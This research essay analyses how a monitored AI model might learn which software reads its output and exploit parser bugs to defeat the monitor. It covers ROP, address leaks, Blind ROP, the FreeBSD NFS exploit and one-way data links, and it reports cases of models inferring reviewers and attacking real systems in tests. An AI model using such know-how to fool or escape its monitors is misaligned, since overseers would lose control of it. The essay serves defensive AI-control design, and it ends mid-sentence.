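A model can easily learn that a monitor exists, and it has a fair chance of guessing which product reads its output if that product is popular open-source software. It could rarely guess the exact build and settings without inside access. But a model that also does engineering work for the company running the monitor may be able to look all of this up, and AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic.

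### Four levels of knowledge

A model might know only that a monitor exists. It might also know which component does the parsing, which version of it the operator installed, and even which build and settings the operator uses. A build is one compiled copy of a version. Two companies that compile the same source code with different compilers or options can get programs whose instructions are at different places in memory.

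How much the model needs to know depends on the type of bug.

| Level | What the model knows | Bugs for which this could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Software records its output, and people may read the record | Scripts in careless log viewers; terminal control sequences |
| Component | The product or library that parses the record | Injection and deserialisation bugs that have survived many versions |
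| Version | The release that the operator installed | Bugs that exist in only a few releases, including many crashes from memory corruption |
| Build and settings | The compiled copy and its configuration | Memory corruption that runs the attacker's code; weaknesses in patterns the operator wrote; bugs that only some configurations expose |

Exploiting an injection bug can require very little knowledge of the target's software. The Log4Shell text worked in almost any program that logged it with a vulnerable copy of Log4j, so attackers could send it everywhere without finding out what each target ran.

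Some of the Fluent Bit flaws were so old that an attacker who knew a monitor used Fluent Bit would hardly have needed to know which version. Whether a bug is exploitable can also depend on the software's settings, but attackers can often assume the defaults, since many operators never change them.

Using memory corruption to run code leaves an attacker much less room for error. Witty's author knew the ICQ parser in detail, but the worm could infect only one exact version.

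### Public code and training data

The source code, manuals and example configurations for Fluent Bit and Logstash are public, as are years of security advisories. AI companies train language models on large amounts of public code and text, so a current model's training data probably includes much of this material. The model would have learned which log collectors are popular, how operators usually connect them and what kinds of mistakes their developers have made.

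Training is less reliable for details that differ between versions. A model's training data stops at some date, so an operator who installs updates promptly will soon run releases the model has never seen. Models also remember code imperfectly and can mix up details from different releases. These limits may be one reason GPT-6 Astra reportedly did much worse on ExploitBench when the vulnerabilities were recent. However, most of a mature program stays the same from one release to the next, so an older bug may well survive in a version the model has not seen. If the model can download software, it can fill gaps in its memory by reading the current source.

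A model can even come to expect a reader without any evidence that one exists. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during training, Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, including on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic thinks the habit spread from training tasks whose prompts did mention one, and undid three days of training to remove it. A model with this habit has a crude form of the first level of knowledge before it has examined its surroundings.

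### What companies publish about their monitors

AI companies publish general descriptions of their monitoring so that outsiders can judge whether it is adequate. Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) listed several kinds, including automated checks on the use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and checks on proposed code changes. Its February 2026 risk report listed both again. After a long-running model behaved unexpectedly, OpenAI announced monitoring of the model's whole course of action in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

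Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) names the classifier, an AI model that scores transcripts of internal use, and roughly describes which transcripts it sees. These details would help a monitored model trying to persuade the classifier, but they would be much less useful for finding parser bugs, because the classifier's name does not reveal which program decoded the transcript beforehand.

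Companies can also reveal the names of components when they disclose security problems. Cloudflare published which of its logging software Log4Shell had affected, because its customers wanted to know whether they were at risk. Job advertisements, conference talks and a software vendor's list of customers can also reveal which components a company uses. These details go out of date, but logging software is expensive to replace, so companies rarely change it.

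Anthropic left details of known weaknesses in its monitoring system out of the public version of its April report, partly to keep them out of future search results and training data. The company says a sufficiently well-informed AI could in principle predict some gaps in coverage. When it asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses, none mentioned the ones it had in mind. This is one of the few direct tests of what models know about their own monitors, and the result is reassuring. But the test was about coverage rather than parsers, and a model might not share everything it suspects.

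### Clues in the model's surroundings

An agent that can run commands can learn a lot about the machine it is using. In the running example, the log collector is on the monitored side of the link. If it shares a machine with the agent, the agent may be able to see it in the list of running programs, read its configuration file and check its version. Error messages sometimes contain the same information. An operator can prevent most of this by running the collector on another machine, or at least outside the agent's sandbox.

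The decoder is on the far side of the link, so the agent has to infer what it is. The collector's output format is one clue, because some formats belong to a particular family of products. The libraries installed on the agent's machine are another, because companies often use the same few libraries everywhere. Both clues can mislead. For example, a company might buy its monitor from a vendor that uses different software, or a proxy might convert the records into another format before the decoder reads them.

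Current models are good at this sort of investigation when they have enough access. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an incident in which a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. But Claude could examine the affected jobs directly and see the result of every change, and a monitored model could do neither with a decoder behind a one-way link.

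A model can use what it remembers from training without doing anything visible, but searching for clues leaves evidence, because a command that opens the collector's configuration file appears in the transcript. That command would look odd if the agent were repairing a billing program, but normal if it were repairing the company's logging system.

### When the model is also an engineer

Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines merged into its production code, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80 per cent figure conservative because it cannot trace the origin of every line and because some of the remaining code was generated automatically rather than written by people. Its leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experiments.

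Anthropic is probably near the extreme in how much of its code AI writes. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code, the program that lets the model run commands and edit files, wrote about 90 per cent of its own code. It also reports that Microsoft's chief executive put the AI-written share of his company's code at about 30 per cent in April 2025, though that figure is now old. Claude may well have written much of the code that produces its own transcripts.

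If a company keeps its monitoring code in the same repository as the rest of its software, an agent working there might be able to read the decoder's source and the exact version of each library it uses. Repositories often contain build scripts and configuration files too. The agent would then have most of the fourth level of knowledge, and could probably build a local replica of the monitor to test in private. The replica might still differ from the running monitor, since companies do not always install the latest code immediately and usually store passwords and similar settings elsewhere.

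How much a model knows about its monitor's code depends more on whether it can read the code than on whether it wrote it. A language model does not normally remember its earlier sessions, so a copy of Claude that wrote part of a decoder last month knows nothing about it today unless it can open the file, find notes about it or draw on later training that included the code. A model that wrote none of the decoder can learn how it works in a few minutes if it has access to the code. The 80 per cent figure is therefore only indirect evidence of what a model knows. It suggests that Anthropic gives Claude wide access to its code, but it does not show which parts any particular copy can see.

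Other details make broad access seem likely. Anthropic says an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the company's codebase before they can merge. If the monitoring code is in that codebase, a copy of Claude reads every change to it. According to the company's April report, staff use Mythos Preview in areas that include security and deployment safeguards, although the model has no permission to manage access controls. Anthropic also gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code so it could review a risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

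An agent that writes monitoring code could also plant a bug there for a later model to use. Anthropic treats hidden weaknesses in code as a separate risk. Planted bugs call for different defences because the attacker would not need to discover anything. Human review offers some protection against both planted and accidental bugs, but Anthropic says it has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown.

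### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model knows that its monitor uses one of three common log collectors and guesses the most popular, which gives it a 50 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, it has a 20 per cent chance of also guessing the version correctly, and if it gets that right too, a 25 per cent chance of guessing the build and settings. Its chance of getting everything right is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 2.5 per cent.

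Suppose the company wrote the monitor itself and never published the code. The model would have to guess which public JSON library the code relies on. Its chances of being right might be 20 per cent for the library, 10 per cent for the version and 10 per cent for the build and settings. If the model could read the company's repository, those chances might rise to 95, 90 and 80 per cent. They would still fall short of 100 per cent because the files may be out of date or incomplete.

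| What the model gets right | Common collector, guessing | In-house monitor, guessing | In-house monitor, reading the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 50% | 20% | 95% |
| Component and version | 10% | 2% | 86% |
| Component, version, build and settings | 2.5% | 0.2% | 68% |

How much the probability falls from one row to the next depends on how precise the model's guess has to be. If a bug exists in versions that account for 80 per cent of installations of the common collector, the model needs only a version in that range, and its chance of knowing enough is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, instead of 10 per cent. The last step can also be easier, because many operators install a ready-made build from the product's developers and keep the default settings. If that raised the final factor from one quarter to nine tenths, the chance of getting everything right would be 9 per cent instead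 of 2.5 per cent.

The last two columns differ from each other much more than the first two do, so in this example it matters far more whether the model can read the code than whether the operator chose a public product or wrote its own.

### Recognising a test is easier than identifying software

Models can often tell whether they are in a test, which might suggest that they could also identify the software around them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each model a transcript followed by a question about where it came from, and combined the answers to up to five such questions into a score.

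The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did better than its predecessors.

Models also say, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said this rose from 20 to 80 per cent during its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. The same paper found that simple statistical tools could separate test prompts from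 real ones using the internal activity of all six models it examined.

Recognising a test still takes much less information than identifying a software stack. Whether something is a test has two possible answers, so a perfect answer supplies at most one bit. If a monitor could use any one of three components, each with 20 plausible versions and ten plausible builds of each version, there would be 600 possibilities, and identifying the right one would take about nine bits if they were all equally likely.

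A model may recognise a test from an unnaturally tidy task or an invented company name, but neither helps it identify the JSON library its monitor uses. Li and colleagues found that about 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real transcripts came from which model had written them. All the models they compared rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Some apparent awareness of the setting may therefore be a reaction to writing style.

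Models can misjudge even the simpler question of whether their surroundings are real. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests in which their instructions wrongly said they had no internet access. A letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, in the US Congress, quotes Anthropic's account of one case. Mythos 5 correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". A model that can misread so much evidence about its surroundings may also be confidently wrong about which program is reading its output.

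Making tests more convincing can reveal a company's internal software to the model. Anthropic says some of its alignment tests now include copies of its real codebases and start from real staff sessions. A company that does this can leave its monitoring code out of the copies.

### Is secrecy worth having?

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Security engineers apply the same principle to other systems, because secrets about a design tend to leak and replacing a whole design is much harder than changing a key. A monitor that is safe only if nobody knows which decoder it uses would fail this standard.

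Secrecy still has some use despite the principle. In the worked example, hiding the code reduced the model's chance of guessing the component and version from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. An attacker also cannot buy a copy of an unpublished monitor and take it apart, as researchers could with ISS's commercial software. A model that has to guess may build an exploit for the wrong program, or waste time and attract attention while it looks for clues.

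In-house code, however, has usually had less testing by outsiders. Researchers have fuzzed popular open-source parsers for years and reported what they found, whereas a private decoder may have had only a handful of reviewers. This could cancel the benefit of secrecy. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a common collector has a 10 per cent chance of containing a bug the model could use, and an in-house monitor a 50 per cent chance. Multiplying by the chances of knowing the component and version gives 0.10 × 0.10 for the collector and 0.50 × 0.02 for the in-house monitor, or 1 per cent in each case.

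If the model can read the repository, its chance of knowing enough rises to about 86 per cent for either monitor. The combined figures become about 9 per cent for the common collector and 43 per cent for the in-house monitor. Secrecy no longer helps once the model has access, but the in-house parser still has its untested bugs. A company whose agents work throughout its codebase therefore has a weak case for writing its own parser, at least if obscurity is the main reason.

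A company can get some outside testing without publishing everything. Anthropic lets its internal stress-testing team and some outside reviewers see text that it removed from its public report. A staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several that the company had not known about, though none was as severe as those it already knew of. But Anthropic also makes the removed text available to its technical employees more broadly, so an agent with their access could read it too.

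Of the secrets a monitor could rely on, address randomisation comes closest to Kerckhoffs's idea of a key, because the operating system chooses new addresses when it starts a program and no repository contains them. Deliberate variation between parsers relies partly on the same idea. A version number is a poor key because it has few plausible values and may stay the same for months.

Limiting which agents can read the monitoring code is probably the most useful restriction, but it could mean losing AI reviewers that find real bugs. Anthropic estimates that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. A company could keep most of that benefit by storing the monitoring code in a separate repository and having copies of the model review it in an isolated environment. Those copies would not pass on what they learned to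 the copies doing ordinary work, as long as the company also kept their notes and the code out of later training data.

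## What does an attacker lose without feedback?

Without feedback, an attacker can rarely use memory corruption to run code, but it can still exploit most injection bugs. A model that has read all of its monitor's source code still doesn't know where the running decoder is in memory, or whether an exploit worked. A one-way link prevents the model from learning either fact, unless something else on the monitored side reveals them.

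### Development feedback and target feedback

An attacker building an exploit gets *development feedback* by running the software on trial inputs and watching what happens. When it uses the exploit, it may also get *target feedback*, meaning replies from the real target.

A local replica can provide feedback during development if the model knows which software to copy, can obtain it and can run it unobserved. *SWE-Test* (2026) gives an idea of how much such feedback helps. It tested whether models could write an input that would reach a chosen function in a program and then satisfy a particular condition there. When a tool checked their attempts, the models reached the function in 75.2 per cent of trials and met the condition in 48.4 per cent of those. Without the tool, the figures were 62.6 and 30.8 per cent. Multiplying each pair gives an overall success rate of about 36 per cent with feedback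 and 19 per cent without it.

Exploitation seems to depend on feedback even more. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) describes a group of cooperating AI agents that find and exploit vulnerabilities. Removing the feedback from running code cut the agents' success rate on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, from 59.1 to 17.5 per cent, and on another benchmark from 12.5 per cent to zero. Exercises like these often include a live target, so the drop may also reflect the loss of feedback from the target.

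A replica is only useful for memory corruption if it closely matches the real program. *Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues) compared copies of one version of the web server nginx, compiled for three releases of the same operating system. The code started at a different address in each copy, and the number of code fragments useful to an attacker ranged from 206 to 323. According to the paper, a one-byte difference can defeat an exploit prepared in advance.

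Even a perfect replica of the decoder can't provide feedback from the real one. It doesn't reveal the addresses the operating system chose for the real decoder, any settings the operator changed, or whether the attack worked.

### Why address randomisation usually calls for a leak

Suppose the decoder in the running example copies a field into a fixed-size space without checking the field's length. Memory just beyond that space often holds a *return address*, the location where the processor continues when the current function ends. A field that is too long can overwrite this address and so change where the processor goes next.

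The W^X rule stops the attacker from putting new instructions in the field and running them. Attackers usually get around this with *return-oriented programming* (ROP), which reuses short fragments of the program's own code. The attacker's input lists the fragments' addresses in the order they should run, and every address has to be right.

A replica shows how far apart the fragments are. But address randomisation loads the code at a new address each time the program starts, so addresses copied from the replica will usually send the processor to the wrong place and crash the decoder. Attackers could often guess the new address on older 32-bit systems, but Bittau and colleagues consider this impractical on 64-bit ones.

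One leaked address is often enough to locate the code around it, because a block of code moves together. For example, suppose that in the replica, a library has a function 4,000 bytes after its start and a useful fragment 10,000 bytes after its start. If the attacker learns that the function is at address 7,004,000 on the real target, the library must start at 7,000,000 and the fragment must be at 7,010,000. The attacker can then put the correct address in its next message. This ordinarily takes at least two messages with a reply in between, and a one-way link carries no replies.

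Many programs also place a secret number called a *canary* in front of the return address, and stop if the number has changed by the time the function ends. An overflow that overwrites the canary has to write the same number back, so the attacker needs to learn this secret too.

The leak can come from intended behavior as well as from a memory bug. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a place where the Linux kernel deliberately gives one of its own addresses to ordinary programs. An attacker already running a program on the machine could read that address, but a sender on the far side of a one-way link could not.

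Some memory-corruption exploits need no leak. A bug may let the attacker change a neighbouring value, such as a record's length or a flag that marks it for review, without redirecting the processor. Part of the program may also stay at a fixed address, as a Linux program's main code usually did in 2014, when Bittau and colleagues wrote their paper.

An exploit can also find addresses while it runs, if the target runs it as a program. ExploitBench, the test based on Chrome's JavaScript engine, replays its more advanced exploits with several random memory layouts, and Cheng and colleagues note that an address copied from an earlier run would therefore fail. A JavaScript exploit can read an address, do the subtraction and use the result in a single delivery, without sending anything back to the attacker.

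This may partly explain a difference in ExploitGym's results. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences on, 45 per cent (17 of 38) of Mythos Preview's exploits for the JavaScript engine still worked, compared with 23 per cent of those for ordinary programs. The comparison is rough because the two groups had different defences.

A JSON record can't do calculations of this sort unless a bug lets it. But the malware scanners that Ormandy attacked ran parts of the files they inspected. A monitor that ran parts of a model's output could let an exploit collect its own feedback.

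### The FreeBSD exploit

Mythos Preview's attack on the FreeBSD operating system shows how much an exploit may rely on replies even without address randomisation. The 17-year-old bug, CVE-2026-4747, was in FreeBSD's server for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. The server copied up to 400 bytes of each request into a space with room for only 96. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found the bug and built the exploit in several hours, with no human help after the initial request.

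Two defences were missing. FreeBSD did not randomise its kernel's addresses, so the attacker could work out the location of useful code from a copy of the system. The function also had no canary, because the compiler option in use added canaries only to functions with arrays of characters, and this one used an array of integers.

The attacker still needed information about the particular server, which rejected any request without an identifier that matched an active session. An attacker could open a session without logging in, but to write the identifier, they needed the machine's host ID and start time, for which there were about 4.3 billion (2³²) possibilities. Mythos Preview avoided most of the guessing by sending a different request, which servers that support a newer version of NFS answer for anyone. The reply revealed the host ID and the approximate start time, so finding the exact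 time took only a few guesses.

The exploit then took six requests, because the attacker's instructions were over 1,000 bytes long and each request could hold only 200. The first five requests wrote pieces of data into unused memory, and the sixth used that data to add the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in as administrator.

In its security advisory, FreeBSD (2026) credits the discovery to Carlini "using Claude". The advisory is inconsistent about who could carry out the attack. FreeBSD writes in one passage that a client could trigger the overflow without authenticating, and in another that an authenticated user could run code in the kernel. The first passage fits Anthropic's account.

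A strictly one-way link would have blocked the reply containing the host ID and start time. It would also have made the new administrator key useless, since logging in requires a two-way connection. The attacker would have needed an action that worked without a login, such as changing how the machine handled later records. But the six requests could probably still have crossed the link, because Carlini and colleagues don't mention any reply that the attacker had to read between requests.

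The attacker could also have tried to guess the missing values. A wrong identifier only caused the server to reject the request. If the attacker sent all six requests with each guess, it would not need to know which guess was right. Covering every possibility would take about 26 billion requests, or 30 days at 10,000 requests per second. An operator monitoring traffic volume, as GCSB advises, should notice this.

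Inside knowledge could make guessing much easier. If an agent found the host ID in the company's records and knew the start time to within an hour, it would have at most 3,600 possibilities to try. At six requests each and the same speed, trying them all would take about two seconds.

### Blind ROP

A very small amount of feedback from the target can sometimes replace detailed knowledge of a program. Bittau and colleagues developed Blind ROP, a method for attacking a server without having its source code or compiled program. It requires an overflow that the attacker knows how to trigger, a server that restarts after a crash, and a way to see whether each attempt caused a crash.

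The method starts by finding the canary one byte at a time. The attacker overwrites only the first byte with a guess. A wrong guess crashes the server, but a correct one leaves the canary unchanged, so the server keeps running. Each byte has 256 possible values, so finding an eight-byte canary takes at most 8 × 256, or 2,048, attempts. Guessing all eight bytes together could take 2⁶⁴ attempts, or about 18 billion billion.

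The attacker finds a usable return address in a similar way, which defeats address randomisation. It then tests other addresses, using crashes and pauses to identify useful code fragments, until it can make the server send back a copy of the program it is running. With that copy, it can build the rest of the exploit by ordinary methods.

Bittau and colleagues tested their automated tool on nginx, on the database MySQL, and on a small server that a colleague had written and whose code they had not seen. It took control of each one in under 4,000 requests and 20 minutes. They also wrote a version for nginx that used knowledge of its source code and took fewer than 1,000 requests.

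Keeping the exact build of a monitor secret is weak protection if the monitored model can tell when the monitor crashes. For some bugs, the model could work out what it needs from a few thousand crashes, without guessing the build or looking it up. A strictly one-way link would stop Blind ROP because the model could neither detect the crashes nor receive a copy of the monitor's program.

Operators can also choose new addresses and a new canary after every crash. Blind ROP then fails against programs whose code is fully randomised, because what the attacker learned from one attempt no longer applies to the next. Many servers in 2014 instead replaced a crashed worker by copying a running process, so the new worker had the same addresses and canary.

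Another defence is to delay each restart. With a 30-second delay, 1,000 attempts would take about eight hours. But each crash would then leave a longer gap in the monitor's oversight, unless the monitored model has to stop too.

Blind ROP has limits even when crashes are visible. Bittau and colleagues applied it only to simple overflows of the type described above, and many memory bugs are more complicated. The attack is also easy to detect, since nginx logs every crash. Even a few dozen unexplained crashes in an AI monitor should prompt someone to investigate.

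### Feedback that remains around a one-way link

A data diode blocks replies only on its own path. The monitored model may learn about the monitor's behaviour in other ways.

| Signal | How it might reach the model | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The collector records that a message arrived | The receiving software is running |
| Delay or throttling | Commands take longer when the monitor falls behind | Some inputs are slow to process, or the decoder has stalled |
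| Blocked action | The agent's framework refuses a command | The monitor is working, and its classifier objected |
| Restart | The agent's session pauses when monitoring stops | A recent input may have crashed the monitor |
| Engineering record | The agent reads a crash report or bug ticket | Which component failed, and perhaps how |

Acknowledgements are the easiest to control. With a data diode, they come from the proxy on the monitored side and show only that the proxy accepted the message. But if an operator builds a "one-way" link from firewall rules on an ordinary network connection, the acknowledgements may come from the monitor itself.

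Feedback from blocked actions is harder to avoid. A monitor that approves each command before the agent runs it has to send back a decision, so its link cannot be strictly one-way. If a command that the monitor normally blocks goes through, the model has reason to think something has changed. Monitors that only review actions afterwards avoid this leak, but they can't prevent the first harmful action.

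Stopping the agent when its monitor crashes creates a similar conflict. It prevents the agent from acting without oversight, but may also let it infer that the last input had an effect. An operator could end the session and start a new one without the old notes, so that the new copy of the model would not remember the input or learn that it had worked. The operator could also stop sessions at random times unrelated to crashes, although this would interrupt useful work.

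Engineering records matter most when the monitored model also maintains the company's software. A crash report might name the faulty function and list the memory addresses in use at the time. Those addresses go out of date once the decoder restarts with new ones, but the report would still confirm that the bug was real.

### The Naval Research Laboratory's Pump

Long before AI monitors existed, military engineers had to build systems that sent messages from a less secret computer to a more secret one without letting information flow back. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, observed that a sender needs an acknowledgement to confirm that a message arrived, but that the timing of acknowledgements can carry information back.

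The leak arises when the message buffer between the two computers is full. The sender then has to wait for the receiver to remove a message, so the length of the wait reveals how quickly the receiver is working. A hostile program on the receiving side could exploit this by waiting one unit of time to signal a 0 and two units to signal a 1. If the shortest possible acknowledgement time is *T*, at most 1/*T* bits per unit of time can leak this way.

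The Pump is a trusted device that sits between the computers and buffers up to *n* messages. It stores each message, then acknowledges it after a random delay. It matches its average acknowledgement time to the receiver's average over the most recent messages. This slows the sender to roughly the receiver's speed, so the buffer rarely fills, and the randomness hides the receiver's response to any particular message.

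The random delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and there is no fixed maximum. Kang and Moskowitz rejected a uniform distribution because it has a maximum. A hostile receiver could signal by waiting longer than the maximum, and the sender would know that the delay was not random.

Kang and Moskowitz estimate that the Pump reduces the worst-case leak to 1/(*nT*). For example, if *T* is one millisecond and the buffer holds *n* = 100 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10. Part of their argument rests on judgement, because they did not fully analyse a strategy in which the receiver signals by changing its average speed. They later modelled the Pump's behaviour in more detail with Gorantla, Kadloor and others (2012). Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues proposed a variant called the Quantized Pump in *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*.

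Even ten bits per second could be enough for an attack, since the 4,000 yes-or-no answers that Blind ROP needs would take less than seven minutes at that rate. However, the limit assumes that hostile programs at both ends are cooperating. Before a takeover, the monitor sends no deliberate signals, so the monitored model would probably get much less information. After a takeover, the attacker's code could use the acknowledgements to report back.

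The Pump also cannot hide a long monitor failure from the sender. If the monitor crashes and restarts quickly, the buffer can hold messages in the meantime. If the monitor stays down, the buffer fills and the Pump can no longer accept messages.

DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, endorses an argument by Moskowitz and Kang that nobody can fully eliminate hidden channels of this kind without significant operational drawbacks. An AI monitor may be able to accept one of those drawbacks, the loss of acknowledgements. If the collector numbers its records, the monitor can detect a gap and alert the operator without replying to the sender, though the missing record may be lost for good.

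### Which bugs suffer most from silence

Without feedback, bugs that only disclose information are nearly useless to an attacker, and memory-corruption bugs that run the attacker's code become much less useful. To exploit a memory-corruption bug, the attacker may need a second vulnerability that lets its input find and use an address inside the decoder without sending anything back.

Database injection falls in between. Attackers often use error messages and replies to learn how a database is organised. A model attacking across a one-way link would have to know the table and field names in advance, though it could learn them from a replica if the monitor uses a standard product with default settings.

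Attacks that use forged log entries, hidden terminal lines or unsafe deserialisation often need no information from the running program. A model can test them on a replica and send the same text to the real monitor, although they might fail if the real monitor's settings differ. Log4Shell's best-known form is an exception among injection bugs, because it needs an outbound connection. Simple crashes and inputs that exhaust the processor also work almost as well without feedback.

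Missing feedback may matter least for a script in a log viewer, because the script runs as a program in the reviewer's browser. It can examine the page, find the control it needs and check the result without sending anything to the model that wrote it. The model still won't know whether anyone has opened the log, so it may have to choose between waiting indefinitely and acting while the monitor still works.

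## How likely is an exploit to work on the first attempt?

An injection exploit built for the software its target runs will usually work on the first attempt, but a memory-corruption exploit that has to guess addresses will usually crash the target. Some memory-corruption exploits avoid guessing by making the parser compute the addresses, but the known examples used file formats much richer than JSON.

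### One chance in 256

In January 2026, Google's Project Zero published an exploit for an audio decoder on the Pixel 9 phone. Google's messaging app transcribes audio messages as they arrive, so the phone decodes them before its owner opens anything. Google Project Zero (2026) estimates that the exploit took eight person-weeks to build.

The decoder, made by Dolby, reads a length from the audio file and reserves that much memory. A very large length overflows the arithmetic, so the decoder reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. The exploit used this to change addresses that the decoder had stored in memory. The full addresses were unknown, but the exploit could overwrite only their last few digits.

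Address randomisation also affected one of those last digits, which had 16 possible values. The exploit relied on two guesses of such a digit, one for the decoder's working memory and one for its code, so the chance that both were right was 1 in 256. Fewer than 10 per cent of runs crashed for an unrelated reason.

The decoder restarted about three seconds after a crash, and the attacker could then send the messages again. Google Project Zero puts the average time to success at around six minutes, half the time that 256 attempts would take. That is correct if each failure rules out one possibility. If the addresses change at every restart, the average is 256 attempts, or about 13 minutes, and even that would be acceptable to most people attacking a phone.

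Brand (2015) faced the same odds when he attacked an Android media parser by guessing an address. His exploit succeeded 15 times in 4,096 attempts, close to the 16 expected from a 1 in 256 chance. The quickest success took about 30 seconds and the slowest more than an hour. SecurityWeek reported a success rate of roughly 4 per cent per minute.

These odds would be much worse for a model whose monitor stops after a crash and alerts a person. The model would get one guess, with a 99.6 per cent chance of causing a crash that somebody investigates.

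A more patient attacker might have improved the odds on the Pixel. Project Zero's researcher had an idea for removing each of the two guesses, but expected the work to take several more months. AI may shorten such work, judging by Mythos Preview's reliable V8 exploit, and the researcher often used Google's Gemini to write the scripts that generated parts of the audio files. But the researcher considered the Dolby bug exceptionally good for an attacker because it could copy memory as well as overwrite it, so a typical bug in a log decoder would probably give worse odds.

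### Exploits that find the addresses themselves

Some exploits used in real attacks did not depend on guesswork. The best known is FORCEDENTRY, which the spyware company NSO Group used against iPhones. Beer and Groß (2021) analysed a copy that Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had captured from an attack on a Saudi activist.

FORCEDENTRY arrived through Apple's iMessage service as a file whose name ended in ".gif". The iPhone treated the file as a PDF based on its contents, not its name, and passed an image inside it to a decoder for JBIG2, a 1990s compression format for scanned black-and-white documents.

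A JBIG2 image is a list of drawing commands. To save space, a command can reuse the shape of a letter that appeared earlier on the page, then correct individual pixels with logical operations such as AND and XOR. These commands should affect only the picture, but a bug let the attacker corrupt the decoder's record of the page's size. The decoder then treated memory far beyond the page as part of the picture, so the drawing commands could read and change that memory one bit at a time.

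Logical operations of this kind can be combined to perform any calculation. FORCEDENTRY used more than 70,000 commands to build a small computer inside the decoder, including circuits for adding and comparing 64-bit numbers. The computer searched memory and did the arithmetic the attack needed during a single pass through the file. JBIG2 has no scripting language, so this was an unusually literal example of Dullien's accidental computer.

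In December 2025, Google Project Zero described a similar technique in image files aimed at Samsung phones. Six of these files appeared on VirusTotal, a malware-scanning site, between July 2024 and February 2025. They used DNG, a raw photo format that can list corrections for the decoder to apply, such as adding a number to part of the picture or replacing each pixel value according to a table. A bug again let these corrections reach memory outside the picture.

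Like the Pixel exploit, the Samsung exploit had to change the last digits of an address, one of which had 16 possible values. Instead of guessing that digit, it supplied a replacement table with an entry for each possibility, and the decoder looked up the right one. The tables also covered seven versions of Samsung's image library, so the attackers didn't need to know which version a phone had.

The exploit also had to handle randomness in where the phone placed each block of memory. It filled memory with thousands of dummy corrections to make the layout predictable, then used one extra correction to put two important blocks in the right order. Without that correction, they would have been in the right order only half the time.

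In an earlier attack on the same Samsung library, Jurczyk (2020) needed feedback from the target, so he built a remote oracle, delivered by picture message, to learn the memory addresses before completing the attack. The later exploit used a different bug and needed no oracle, so attacking a parser may not always require feedback from the target, even when it seems to.

The Samsung and iPhone exploits were designed to be "one-shot", but nobody has published how often they worked. Researchers are also more likely to obtain exploits that attackers use widely. The Samsung attackers seem to have been unsure of some details, because two of the images, possibly sent to the same person on the same day, targeted different Android memory allocators. The victim also probably had to tap the image to download it.

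Some image exploits don't build a computer from the format's own commands. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes a later attack that used the WebP image format and didn't build one, although the paper's author had expected it to.

### Could plain text do the same?

JBIG2 and DNG files contain operations that the decoder carries out in order, and a later operation can use the results of an earlier one. JSON doesn't give an attacker this ability, because a JSON text only lists values for the parser to store. It has no way to add two numbers, copy an earlier value or choose between alternatives.

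A bug in a JSON parser could still let the model overwrite memory, but the model would have to choose what to write before sending the text. If the right value depended on a random address, the model would have to guess it, as in the Pixel exploit. It might also have to guess more of the address, because the Pixel exploit needed to change only part of each address, and many bugs do not allow partial changes.

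Other software in the monitor may be more useful to an attacker. For example, common compression formats contain instructions to copy text that appeared earlier. Combined with a suitable bug, such an instruction might copy an address to a useful place even if the attacker does not know the address. In the running example, the log collector compresses the records, so the monitored model does not write these instructions. It would write them if the monitor unpacked an archive the model created.

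The same applies to images and PDFs. If the monitor opens them for its classifier, the model can use whatever operations their formats provide. The log viewer is the extreme case because it runs in a browser, which is designed to run scripts. JSON's simplicity therefore protects only the code that reads JSON.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model has a 0.3 chance of having built its exploit for the right software. If it has, there is a 0.5 chance that the software contains a bug the model can exploit. If it does, there is a 0.5 chance that the monitor's settings leave that bug reachable. The chance that all three hold is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075.

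If the exploit must also guess addresses, with a 1 in 256 chance of guessing correctly, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.075 ÷ 256, which is about 0.0003, or one in 3,400.

Now suppose that the model can try repeatedly without any consequences, and that the monitor chooses new addresses each time. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

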